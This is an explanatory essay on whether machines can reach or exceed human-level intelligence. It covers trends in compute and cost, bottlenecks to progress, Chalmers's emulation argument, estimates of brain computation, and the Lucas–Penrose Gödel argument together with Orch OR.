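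Some of the gains came after the initial training on text. Faisal reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning, which also uses computation, accounts for much of the difference. A developer that can no longer afford to train a larger text predictor therefore still has ways to improve the one it has.

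Prices have fallen even faster than training has improved. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Epoch AI, the research group that published the work, puts the fall at about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

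The price of matching a given score falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Companies may also sell below cost to win customers. A falling price for performance that models have already reached does not guarantee that better performance will be available at any price.

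### If spending froze

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computation grows tenfold each year. They get this figure by multiplying annual gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and about 3 times from better algorithms, then rounding down. If spending stopped growing, effective computation would still grow about 4.5-fold a year, or about fourfold if rounded down. If chips also stopped improving, better algorithms alone would still increase it about threefold a year.

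| Years from now | Spending keeps growing (10 a year) | Spending frozen (4 a year) | Spending and chips frozen (3 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 64 | 27 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1,024 | 243 |

On these figures, a freeze would make three years' progress take five. A crash that permanently halved spending would add about six months to the delay, because efficiency would double in that time. Today's abilities would also keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues calculate that work that takes $1 billion of computing now would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Even if nobody trained a better model, ordinary firms could eventually afford to repeat the most expensive achievements of 2026.

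However, effective computation is not the same as ability. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05 used earlier, a 1,024-fold increase would cut the reducible part of a model's prediction error by only 29 per cent, and nobody can infer from that figure what the model could do.

The example also treats the factors as independent, though researchers need computers to discover better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

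(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If a company kept all its researchers but halved their computing power, progress would slow by about 27 per cent, because 0.5^0.45 is 0.73. AI systems could make up for this by adding research labour, but each addition would help less than the last. The threefold annual gain comes from a decade when the industry was expanding its research every year, so it would probably shrink if research spending stopped growing.

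Some algorithms are also much more useful at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that saves 10 per cent in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If computation stopped growing, part of that saving would never appear. Davidson thinks this effect is small for AI companies, which probably measure their progress every few months at nearly the same scale.

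Patel and Han's experiment suggests a lower figure. If the gains from data and design multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. With hardware still improving, a frozen budget would then yield a gain of less than 200-fold in five years, compared with the 1,024-fold in the table. Their models were small, so they may have missed the savings Davidson describes. But most of the gain they found came from better data, which could run short. A freeze in spending would therefore probably slow progress more than the table suggests. Progress would come close to a halt only if several of these inputs failed at once.

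### Slow experiments and slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive more slowly, at the pace at which people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but companies will still need clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. People also resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) classes even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the label allows for enormous change.

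They do not regard these bottlenecks as fixed, and ask whether computer simulation could replace some drug tests and whether regulators could work differently. Slow adoption also does not make a system less capable. If a hospital refuses to use an excellent diagnostic program, the program is still as good at diagnosis, but the developer loses some revenue. If enough customers refused, there would be less money for the next model.

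Mukunda, a Bloomberg columnist, argues that intelligence achieves little without other inputs. Los Alamos gathered many of the world's best physicists to design the atomic bomb. It accounted for 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium took 80 per cent. He also thinks intelligence is most powerful where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, but a cure for cancer requires experiments on living things, which can take years to respond.

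Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, two spent thinking and eight waiting for results. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would save only two years. Mukunda acknowledges that it might choose better drugs to test, and that could matter more. If half the candidates worked instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many treatments, although each would still take eight years.

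Pinker made a similar point in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that people gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, so a machine could not become all-knowing just by running an algorithm faster. This is a sound objection to the idea that a superintelligence could work everything out by reasoning alone. It does not rule out a machine that proposes and tests explanations as well as people do, or better.

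Much practical knowledge has never been written down. Mukunda contrasts Samuel Langley, whose well-funded aeroplane fell into the Potomac in 1903, with the Wright brothers, who knew from bicycles that a rider can keep an unstable machine upright by constant small corrections. The Wrights also tested up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. A system trained on every book available in 1902 would have lacked those results, and perhaps the feel for balance. But apprentices learn unwritten skills by watching, trying and being corrected, and the Wrights got their measurements by building a wind tunnel. Machines would need similar access to workshops and laboratories, which will be slow and expensive to provide.

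### Ideas that are harder to find

Even in fields where experiments are quick, each advance may take more work than the last. Mukunda cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, which found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also quotes the theoretical physicist Paul Dirac, who remarked that second-rate physicists could easily do first-rate work in the early days of quantum mechanics, whereas by 1975 first-rate physicists struggled to do second-rate work.

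The chip example can also support the other side. Chips kept improving for half a century while the work got harder, because the industry increased its number of researchers by an average of about 6 per cent a year. If AI systems can do research, developers could add their labour much faster than universities train engineers. It is unclear whether they could add it faster than the problems get harder.

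Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, thinks not, at least on present evidence. Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself. But he calculates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In a simplified version of the idea, suppose that every improvement in AI leads to a further improvement one fifth as large. The total is then

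1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1.25

so the feedback adds a quarter to the original gain and then peters out. For growth to feed on itself, each improvement would have to produce another at least as large. A weak loop does not stop progress, however, because people keep supplying new improvements from outside it. Naam expects "incredibly rapid" progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, and he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

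### How surprising would it be?

Williams adds a reason for doubt that does not depend on any particular bottleneck. People who expect superintelligence within a few years are predicting the largest and fastest transformation in human history. Such changes are rare, so he thinks we should start out sceptical and ask for unusually strong evidence.

That is a sensible starting point, but evidence can outweigh it. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. Williams accepts that this history favours his opponents and that none of the reasons for scepticism is decisive. His argument also applies only to sudden change, so it does not count against a prediction that machines will overtake people gradually over a century.

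Most of the obstacles in this debate also hold people back. If a biologist and a machine designed equally good experiments that took five years to produce results, both would have to wait, and the wait would not make the machine less able than the biologist. Similarly, if discoveries in physics are getting harder, physicists face the same difficulty. Such obstacles can delay AI's achievements, but they do not limit its abilities to below the human level.

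Unevenness is a more serious obstacle to AGI, which by definition covers nearly all intellectual tasks. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If that gap lasted, AI could keep breaking records in mathematics without becoming general. Genewein and colleagues describe a reason it might last. Training depends on feedback, and nobody yet knows how to score general intelligence reliably and in enough detail, especially above the human level. Yet human researchers learn to do open-ended work from feedback that is sparse, late and often wrong. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly as the models improve.

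## The naturalist argument that nothing bars machines from human-level thought

Shortages of data, money or useful feedback could hold machines back for decades, but that would not show that human-level thought is beyond them. The case that it is possible in principle starts from the brain, a physical object that already thinks at the human level. If the brain's physical parts can do this, it is hard to see why other physical parts never could. The philosopher David Chalmers set out this reasoning in numbered steps, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is false.

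### The emulation argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. The brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate that machine.
3. An emulation of it would be a human-level AI.
4. So there will be human-level AI before long, unless a defeater intervenes.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "human-level" means at least as intelligent as an average person. Chalmers uses "machine" to mean only a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. A heart is a machine in this sense, and a brain could be one without resembling a computer.

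Chalmers supports premise 2 by citing the steady progress of biology, in which he sees no sign of a limit, and the claim that computers can simulate physical processes to any accuracy, down to the smallest scale. Premise 3 is close to true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone and an emulation reproduces the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a general loss of interest. Chalmers thinks unwillingness, including active prevention, is the most likely defeater. He also counts shortages of resources, but admits that the line between a defeater and a lack of ability is blurry. If humanity could afford an emulation but spent the money on something else, that would be a defeater. But if nobody could ever assemble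 enough computing power, premise 2 would be false, and calling the shortage a defeater wouldn't save the argument.

Awret (2012), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on Chalmers's article, sorts the critics by the premise they attack. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argues that the brain is non-computational. Francis Heylighen, who studies cybernetics, holds that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings. Chalmers replies to 26 commentaries in a second article, also called *The Singularity*. He says that his argument does not equate intelligence with processing information. He adds that engineers could give the system a robot body or simulate an environment along with the brain, which would take more computing power but would not change the argument.

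His timetable is less rigorous than his argument. He guesses that scientists will be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allows another century for the remaining structure of the brain and a third century for bodies and environments, and concedes that such estimates "are not science". In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half, since methods other than emulation might get there first. He also argues from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight, but gives this argument a secondary role.

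### From human level to beyond it

An emulation of an ordinary brain would have ordinary abilities, and a more precise copy would be no smarter. Chalmers therefore needs a further argument for what he calls AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The term is close in meaning to superhuman general intelligence.

Chalmers relies on extendible methods, which are ways of producing intelligence that people can easily improve. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Computer programs and learning algorithms are more promising, because programmers have found ways to improve almost every program ever written. He expects that if human-level AI is possible at all, some learning or evolutionary process could produce it, and people could then refine that process. Brain emulations would help with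 the research. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking in about nine hours, and researchers could modify it in ways they could never modify a living person.

Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit, which counts against the objection that humans are already at or near the top of the scale. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he describes the hundred billion or so human minds that have existed as a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. Nobody has mapped that space, so his description illustrates the idea more than it proves it. But brains evolved under constraints that engineers can relax. A brain has to fit inside a head, grow from a small genome and run on energy from food, and evolution could never scrap the design and start again.

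Chalmers's last step leads to AI++, a system as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. This step depends on a proportionality thesis, that each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose we could measure intelligence on a numerical scale, and each generation of machines were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. After 49 generations, intelligence would have grown more than a hundredfold. If the gains instead halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent. *The Singularity, Again*, a blog post about a discussion of Chalmers's ideas, reports a related doubt from the philosopher Ned Block, who suggested that human intelligence may be a "bag of tricks" that won't explode.

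Nobody knows which pattern would hold, and Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind. But a machine 21 per cent above the best human would still exceed human level, so doubts about an intelligence explosion are not reasons to expect a ceiling there.

### The physical Church–Turing principle

In 1936 Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church proposed the original Church–Turing thesis, that a single universal machine could compute anything people would naturally regard as computable. The thesis implies nothing about physical objects that are not calculating.

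*Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) restates the Church-Turing principle in terms of what physical systems can do, rather than what people regard as computable. In this version, a universal computer can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system", which includes any object on which someone could do an experiment. The computer must work "by finite means", meaning that each step uses only a finite part of it and follows a rule that someone could write out in full. If Deutsch is right, a computer could reproduce whatever a brain does, even if the brain does not follow rules.

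An ordinary digital computer can't meet this standard in the world of classical physics, because the possible states of a classical object form a continuum, like the points on a line, and there are too few programs to match them all. Deutsch's universal machine is therefore a quantum computer. It can do some tasks faster than an ordinary computer, but it can't compute any function that an ordinary computer can't. Nielsen (2015), in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, asks only for simulation to any desired accuracy, and thinks the principle probably has to be weakened in this way to be true.

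Deutsch presents the principle as a claim about nature, like the conservation of energy, because mathematics alone cannot establish what matter can do. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, but he did not prove that no physical device can. A theory that predicted a device able to do this within a fixed time would be testable. The theory would be wrong if the device reported that a program would run for ever and the program then stopped on an ordinary computer. If the theory passed this and many other tests, physicists would have to give up Deutsch's principle.

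Physicists might one day derive the principle from the laws of physics, but Nielsen wrote in 2015 that nobody had done so, partly because nobody has the complete laws. He added that it was unclear whether computers could simulate processes involving quantum gravity, such as black hole evaporation. The emulation argument only needs the principle to hold for brains, which it could do even if it fails for black holes. The physicist Roger Penrose disputes this because he thinks quantum gravity may play a part in thought. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that the principle covers complex systems such as brains.

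Even if the principle is true, it may be useless for building anything. An exact description of 300 interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, can require 2^300 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A brain contains something like 10^26 atoms, so nobody will emulate one atom by atom on an ordinary computer. A practical emulation has to leave out nearly all the detail.

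### How exact a copy must be

The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky rejects the principle. According to Awret, Plotnitsky holds that nobody can simulate the smallest physical processes arbitrarily closely, and that Chalmers has not shown that human-level AI will come soon.

Chalmers replies to this kind of doubt in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. Brains are noisy, so if some part of a thought depended on the tenth decimal place of a voltage, random fluctuations would swamp it and people could not think reliably. A simulation accurate to fewer decimal places should therefore be good enough. Tiny differences can grow in a chaotic system, as they do in the weather, so the simulated person might say something the original would not have said. But the original might have said it too if the noise had been slightly different. A mathematician may likewise try different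 approaches to the same problem on different mornings without being any less able.

This is a good answer to the demand for unlimited precision, but it leaves open which features of the brain a simulation can omit. Rounding a voltage does little harm, but a simulation that ignored an important chemical messenger could fail no matter how many decimal places it kept. Neuroscientists will have to find out which details matter, and they still lack some of the tools. In 2020 they could not reliably measure how a neuron converts its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving normally.

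### How much computation a brain performs

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimation. The method he trusts most starts by counting signals. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, connected by 10^14 to 10^15 junctions called synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, then 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

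He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to match human performance, and sees an under 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is required. He is a philosopher by training and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured lower figures. Some detailed models of single neurons, scaled up to a whole brain, suggest about 10^21.

A brain working at 10^15 operations a second would perform about 10^24 operations in thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds. The largest training runs use close to 10^26, about a hundred times as many.

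| Operations a second in a brain | Total over thirty years | Compared with a training run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | One ten-thousandth |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | One hundredth |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | The same |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | Ten thousand times as much |

On the central estimate, a shortage of computation is not what keeps machines below the human level, though it could be if the true figure were near the bottom row of the table.

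The comparison leaves out a great deal. Having enough computing power to run a mind doesn't help someone who doesn't know what program to run. A lifetime's total also omits evolution. And a computer needs memory as well as operations. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

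Carlsmith's figure is also for matching the brain's performance, and a faithful emulation might take far more computation. In a summary of his work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares the problem to replacing a steel bridge with a brick one. An engineer who studied the old bridge might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not the minimum, since a better design might need fewer. Likewise, studying the brain can show at most that a certain amount of computation is enough.

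The numbers are also a problem for people who expect scale to be enough. If a person can grow up and learn a profession on 10^24 operations, developers have already used a hundred times that many on systems that learn much less efficiently. That supports LeCun's and Bouchard's view that the method is at fault, but it gives no reason to think a better method is impossible.

### The comparison with vitalism

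People have been wrong before about what matter can do. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare today's doubts about machine intelligence with vitalism, the doctrine that living things depend on a force that ordinary matter lacks. In 1828 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, without using a living organism. Chemistry textbooks still treat the synthesis as a landmark.

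Decades later Kelvin was still impressed by the gap. He described the influence of life on matter as "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". The word "hitherto" made that a fair comment on the biology of his time. But in the next sentence he moved from what science had not yet explained to what it never could, calling free will and the growth of plants from seed "infinitely different from any possible result" of atoms coming together by chance.

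Kelvin was less mystical than these lines suggest. He believed that animals get the energy to move from the chemistry of their food, and he was right that the body is not a heat engine. He accepted a physical account of most of the process and saw mystery only in the part he understood least, which was how the will directs the motion.

The story about urea is also oversimplified. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a note that some historians give the synthesis only a small part in the decline of vitalism, and that the real history was probably complex. Ramberg (2000), in *The death of vitalism and the birth of organic chemistry*, calls the textbook version a myth. Ramberg thinks Wöhler and his closest colleagues probably created it soon after the experiment, and points out that one artificial compound could not logically disprove a vital force. A vitalist could accept that chemists had made urea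 and still insist that they would never make an embryo. The comparison still holds, because the case against vitalism rested on decades of physiology rather than a single experiment.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat machine intelligence as the next in a long line of similar guesses that scientists and engineers have proved right. That record is impressive, but solved mysteries are easier to list than unsolved ones, and consciousness is still unsolved. Some puzzles were also solved only when physics changed. Kelvin calculated that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, because no source of energy he knew of could have lasted longer. The Sun is powered by nuclear fusion, which nobody had yet imagined. A puzzle about the mind could likewise point to unknown physics, although fusion turned out to follow physical laws just as burning coal does.

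Being able to explain something also doesn't mean being able to build it. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how stars burn hydrogen, but engineers have still not built a practical fusion power station. The history of science is a good reason to expect that intelligence has a natural explanation, but a much weaker reason to expect that anyone will reproduce it by a particular date.

### Four ways for a human capacity to be special

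Suppose someone says that people have an insight or a spark that machines will always lack. There are four things this could mean:

- The capacity is not physical.
- It is physical, but no computer could compute what it does.
- It is computable, but people could never build it or train a machine to learn it.
- It is real, but intelligent performance does not require it.

Only a non-physical capacity conflicts with naturalism. To limit what machines can do, it would also have to affect behaviour, so some nerve cells in the brain would have to fire without a sufficient physical cause. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, but he does not consider the matter entirely settled because so much about the brain remains unknown. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is something beyond the physical, and he still expects human-level machines. Even if a non-physical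 process influenced the brain, engineers might be able to emulate it or create it artificially.

A naturalist can consistently believe, as Penrose does, that some physical capacity is not computable. That belief contradicts the physical Church–Turing principle, and also computationalism if the capacity is part of thinking. But such a capacity would limit only computers, not machines in general. If neurons exploit some uncomputable process, engineers could try to build a device that exploits it too. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a system restricted to ordinary computation could never create one that goes beyond it. Chalmers replied that this is true only of a system confined to its own digital workings. An ordinary computer connected to a laboratory could direct the construction of a device that used the process, much as people would.

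The easiest position for a naturalist sceptic to defend is that human-level thought is computable but out of reach. A program for it could exist without anybody being able to find it, and training may never find it either. But every child acquires the capacity by growing up, so a finite process can evidently produce it. Evolution took a very long time to arrive at that process and may have been lucky. Still, without an argument that the search is hopeless, this position supports a long delay better than a permanent ceiling.

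Consciousness is the capacity most often said to be unnecessary for intelligent performance. *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, another page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov even though it found its moves in a very different way from him. Deep Blue may have lacked everything that made chess worth playing for Kasparov. Some people say that machines have no real understanding. If that lack ever affects the machines' work, tests should be able to detect it. Otherwise, it may matter a great deal morally, but it cannot stop a machine from outperforming us.

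## The argument that human minds do what no computation can

Penrose believes that thought is physical but not computable. Like the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas before him, he argues from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If the argument works, the computational theory of mind is false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas's version would also mean that nobody could build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a person, even in principle.

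### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms, or starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further statements, all exact enough that a computer could check every step. It is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its denial. Gödel proved that no consistent formal system that can handle simple arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers.

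Take such a system and call it S. Gödel found a way to write a sentence, G, that amounts to this:

G: "G cannot be proved in S."

Suppose someone proved G in S. S is strong enough that it would then also prove that G can be proved, which is the denial of G. That would make S inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, nobody can prove G in S. This is what G states, so G is true.

Sentences about themselves are a well-known source of paradox, but Gödel avoided the trouble by turning talk about proofs into arithmetic. He gave every sentence and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Calculation can then settle whether one number encodes a proof of the sentence encoded by another. Written out in full, G is the statement that no whole number has a certain very complicated property, which is that of encoding a proof of G.

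Adding G to the axioms produces a larger system with an unprovable sentence of its own. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent S cannot prove its own consistency. But S can prove the conditional "if S is consistent, then G is true", and much of the dispute is about the condition that S is consistent.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons roughly as follows:

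1. A machine works by fixed rules from a fixed stock of initial assumptions, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove.
3. So the machine cannot produce that sentence as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
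5. So the person can do something the machine cannot.
6. The same goes for every machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Engineers could build a second machine that proves the first one's Gödel sentence, or one that keeps adding such sentences to its own axioms. Lucas replied that each would be a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Turing had already objected that a person can outdo only one machine at a time this way, and that some other machine could always do better. Lucas thought this missed the point, because he was asking whether a mind is the same thing as a machine, not which is superior.

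His conclusion is therefore much narrower than it sounds. He called the question the machine can't answer "niggling", and he allowed that machines might one day outdo people in nearly all respects, which is all that superhuman general intelligence requires. He even allowed that a sufficiently complex machine might get Gödel's question right and have "a mind of its own". He said we should then stop calling it a machine, but the change of name wouldn't affect what it could do.

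### Do we know that we are consistent?

Step 4 is the weakest. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the machine's system is consistent, and Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To do better than the machine, a person would have to establish that the system is consistent, and there is no reason to think anyone could do that for a system as complicated as a brain.

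People can see that the Gödel sentences of simple systems are true. Most mathematicians are sure that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, so they accept its Gödel sentence, which ordinary arithmetic cannot prove. But a machine with stronger axioms can prove that sentence too.

Lucas knew that nobody could give an absolute proof of the machine's consistency. He answered that the machine is supposed to be a model of us, and that we must assume we are consistent, apart from mistakes, if we are to think at all. That may be a reasonable working assumption, but we don't know that it's true. Lucas mentions naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to contain a contradiction. A machine could also rely on its own reasoning without a proof that it was consistent.

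Another reply challenges step 2, which assumes a consistent system. People contradict themselves, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that we might be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit such a machine, because anything follows from a contradiction, including G. Lucas answered that people don't assert just anything. When we notice a contradiction, we give up one side of it, so he regarded our inconsistencies as malfunctions.

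That is a fair description of people, but it would also fit a program that accepts statements provisionally and withdraws them when they cause trouble. Lucas thought the program's rules for accepting and withdrawing statements would amount to another formal system, with its own Gödel sentence. However, Gödel's theorem in its usual form applies only to lists of statements that some program could print out, and the statements such a program finally settles on need not form a list like that. Putnam later made a similar point against Penrose.

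Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. In *Penrose’s Gödelian argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman quotes a 1951 lecture in which Gödel concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Anyone who thinks some mathematical truths will always be out of human reach can therefore accept Gödel's theorem and still believe the mind is a machine.

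### Penrose's improved version

Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and, more carefully, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He first concludes that mathematicians do not find truths by following an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning it never leads to a falsehood. Chalmers agrees but does not think this threatens AI, because our reasoning might follow a sound algorithm whose soundness we cannot recognize.

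Penrose argued that if a sound program captured our mathematical reasoning, we would recognize that it was sound, because we could check its axioms and rules one at a time. Chalmers replied that a simulated brain would be a huge process that eventually answered yes or no, with no neat axioms to check. Putnam imagined a program as long as the New York telephone book, and thought it unsurprising that we couldn't tell whether it was sound.

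Penrose (1996) answered that he had called such an algorithm far-fetched, not impossible. Mathematicians can settle subtle questions about infinite sets, but he could not see how natural selection would have produced an algorithm for this, since it made no difference to our ancestors' survival. If engineers trained a machine to have such an algorithm, he thought they could work out the formal system from the training procedure, which they would know. But a general ability to reason that evolved for other purposes might work for set theory too, and Penrose himself says that selection favoured a general quality of understanding. Knowing the training procedure doesn't help much either. The developers of a language model have all its training code but still can't guarantee that it will never output a false statement.

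*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument, which doesn't depend on anyone inspecting the algorithm. Chalmers found in it none of the obvious flaws of the earlier versions. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof open to human mathematicians, including me. For short, "I am F".
2. Our methods of proof are sound, so if I am F, then F is sound.
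3. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound. So F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", is also sound.
4. Therefore the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just derived that sentence from the assumption "I am F" by my own methods, and F′ consists of those methods and that assumption. So F′ can prove it.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever system F may be.

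Chalmers rejects step 2, or at least the certainty it requires. The sentence "I do not believe this sentence" shows the problem. If I believe it, I have a false belief. So if all my beliefs are true, I don't believe it, and the sentence is true. But if I am certain that all my beliefs are true, I can conclude that the sentence is true. I then believe it, so I have a false belief after all. This reasoning doesn't depend on my being a computer, so a being with non-computable powers would run into the same contradiction. Chalmers concludes that we may well be sound, but we cannot be certain of it.

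Penrose answers by restricting the argument to statements that a particular computation will never stop. The sentence about belief is not generally of this kind, so a being that asserted only statements of this kind could trust itself without contradiction. His example is an imaginary being that asserts every true statement of this kind and no false ones.

This shows that self-trust need not be contradictory, but no computer could do what Penrose's imaginary being does. The statement that a formal system is consistent is one of those Penrose allows, because it means that a search for a contradiction in the system would never stop. But by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Penrose's argument therefore leaves two possibilities. Either our reasoning is not computable, or we have no guarantee that it is sound. He warns that science would collapse if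 mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. But Chalmers doesn't claim that it is unsound, and scientists constantly rely on instruments and colleagues without a guarantee that they are right.

Penrose accepts that mathematicians make mistakes, but says that they can correct them against an ideal standard and that he is concerned with what they could see in principle. Putnam objected that this confuses actual mathematicians with ideal ones. A person whose brain is computable might still aim at an ideal that no program could fully meet. Penrose asks how a mere computation could have access to such an ideal, but existing programs already meet part of it by identifying a great many of the computations that will run for ever, though none can identify them all.

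Feferman found several technical errors in the book. For example, Penrose had confused consistency with a stronger property. Feferman didn't think these errors undermined the argument by themselves, and Penrose accepted the corrections. Penrose also complained that his critics took computationalism for granted. Feferman didn't, since he thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he still found that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that view.

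### Quantum events in neurons

Penrose needs an exception to the physical Church–Turing principle. Familiar quantum effects would not provide one, so he looks to a part of quantum theory that he thinks is incomplete.

A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being in two places, but anyone who measures it finds it in only one. Physicists call this change collapse, and in the standard theory its outcome is random. Penrose proposes that gravity makes superpositions collapse on their own after a time

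t = ℏ / E

where ℏ is a constant of quantum physics and E is the gravitational energy involved in separating the superposed masses. The more matter takes part, the sooner the collapse. He expects the finished theory of this process to be non-computable.

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, suggested that these collapses take place in microtubules, protein tubes about 25 nanometres across that serve as transport tracks inside cells. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes the resulting theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), in which coordinated collapses produce moments of consciousness. In the original version, a collapse took 25 milliseconds and involved about 20 billion molecules of tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules, which is the amount in a few thousand neurons. A 2014 version allowed collapses after only a ten-millionth of a second, but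 they would involve about 10^15 molecules.

### How long the quantum states could last

Decoherence is the process by which a superposition loses its quantum character as the particles around it disturb it. It should happen quickly in the brain, which is warm, wet and crowded. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) recounts the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that decoherence in microtubules would take about 10^-13 seconds. For the original theory to work, a superposition must last 250 billion times as long.

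Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski recalculated the figure to allow for shielding and for the electrical properties of the surroundings, and argued that Tegmark had assumed too great a distance between the superposed states. On their assumptions, the states would last much longer. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos, 2025) uses a different model and arrives at about a millionth of a second. That would be long enough for the 2014 version of Orch OR but 25,000 times too short for the original. The shorter requirement makes the theory easier to defend, but its supporters must then explain how events lasting a ten-millionth of a second add up to thoughts that take a large fraction of a second.

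According to *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026), estimates for the same proposal differ by a factor of a trillion because they depend on microscopic details that researchers dispute. Calculation is unlikely to settle the matter without better measurements.

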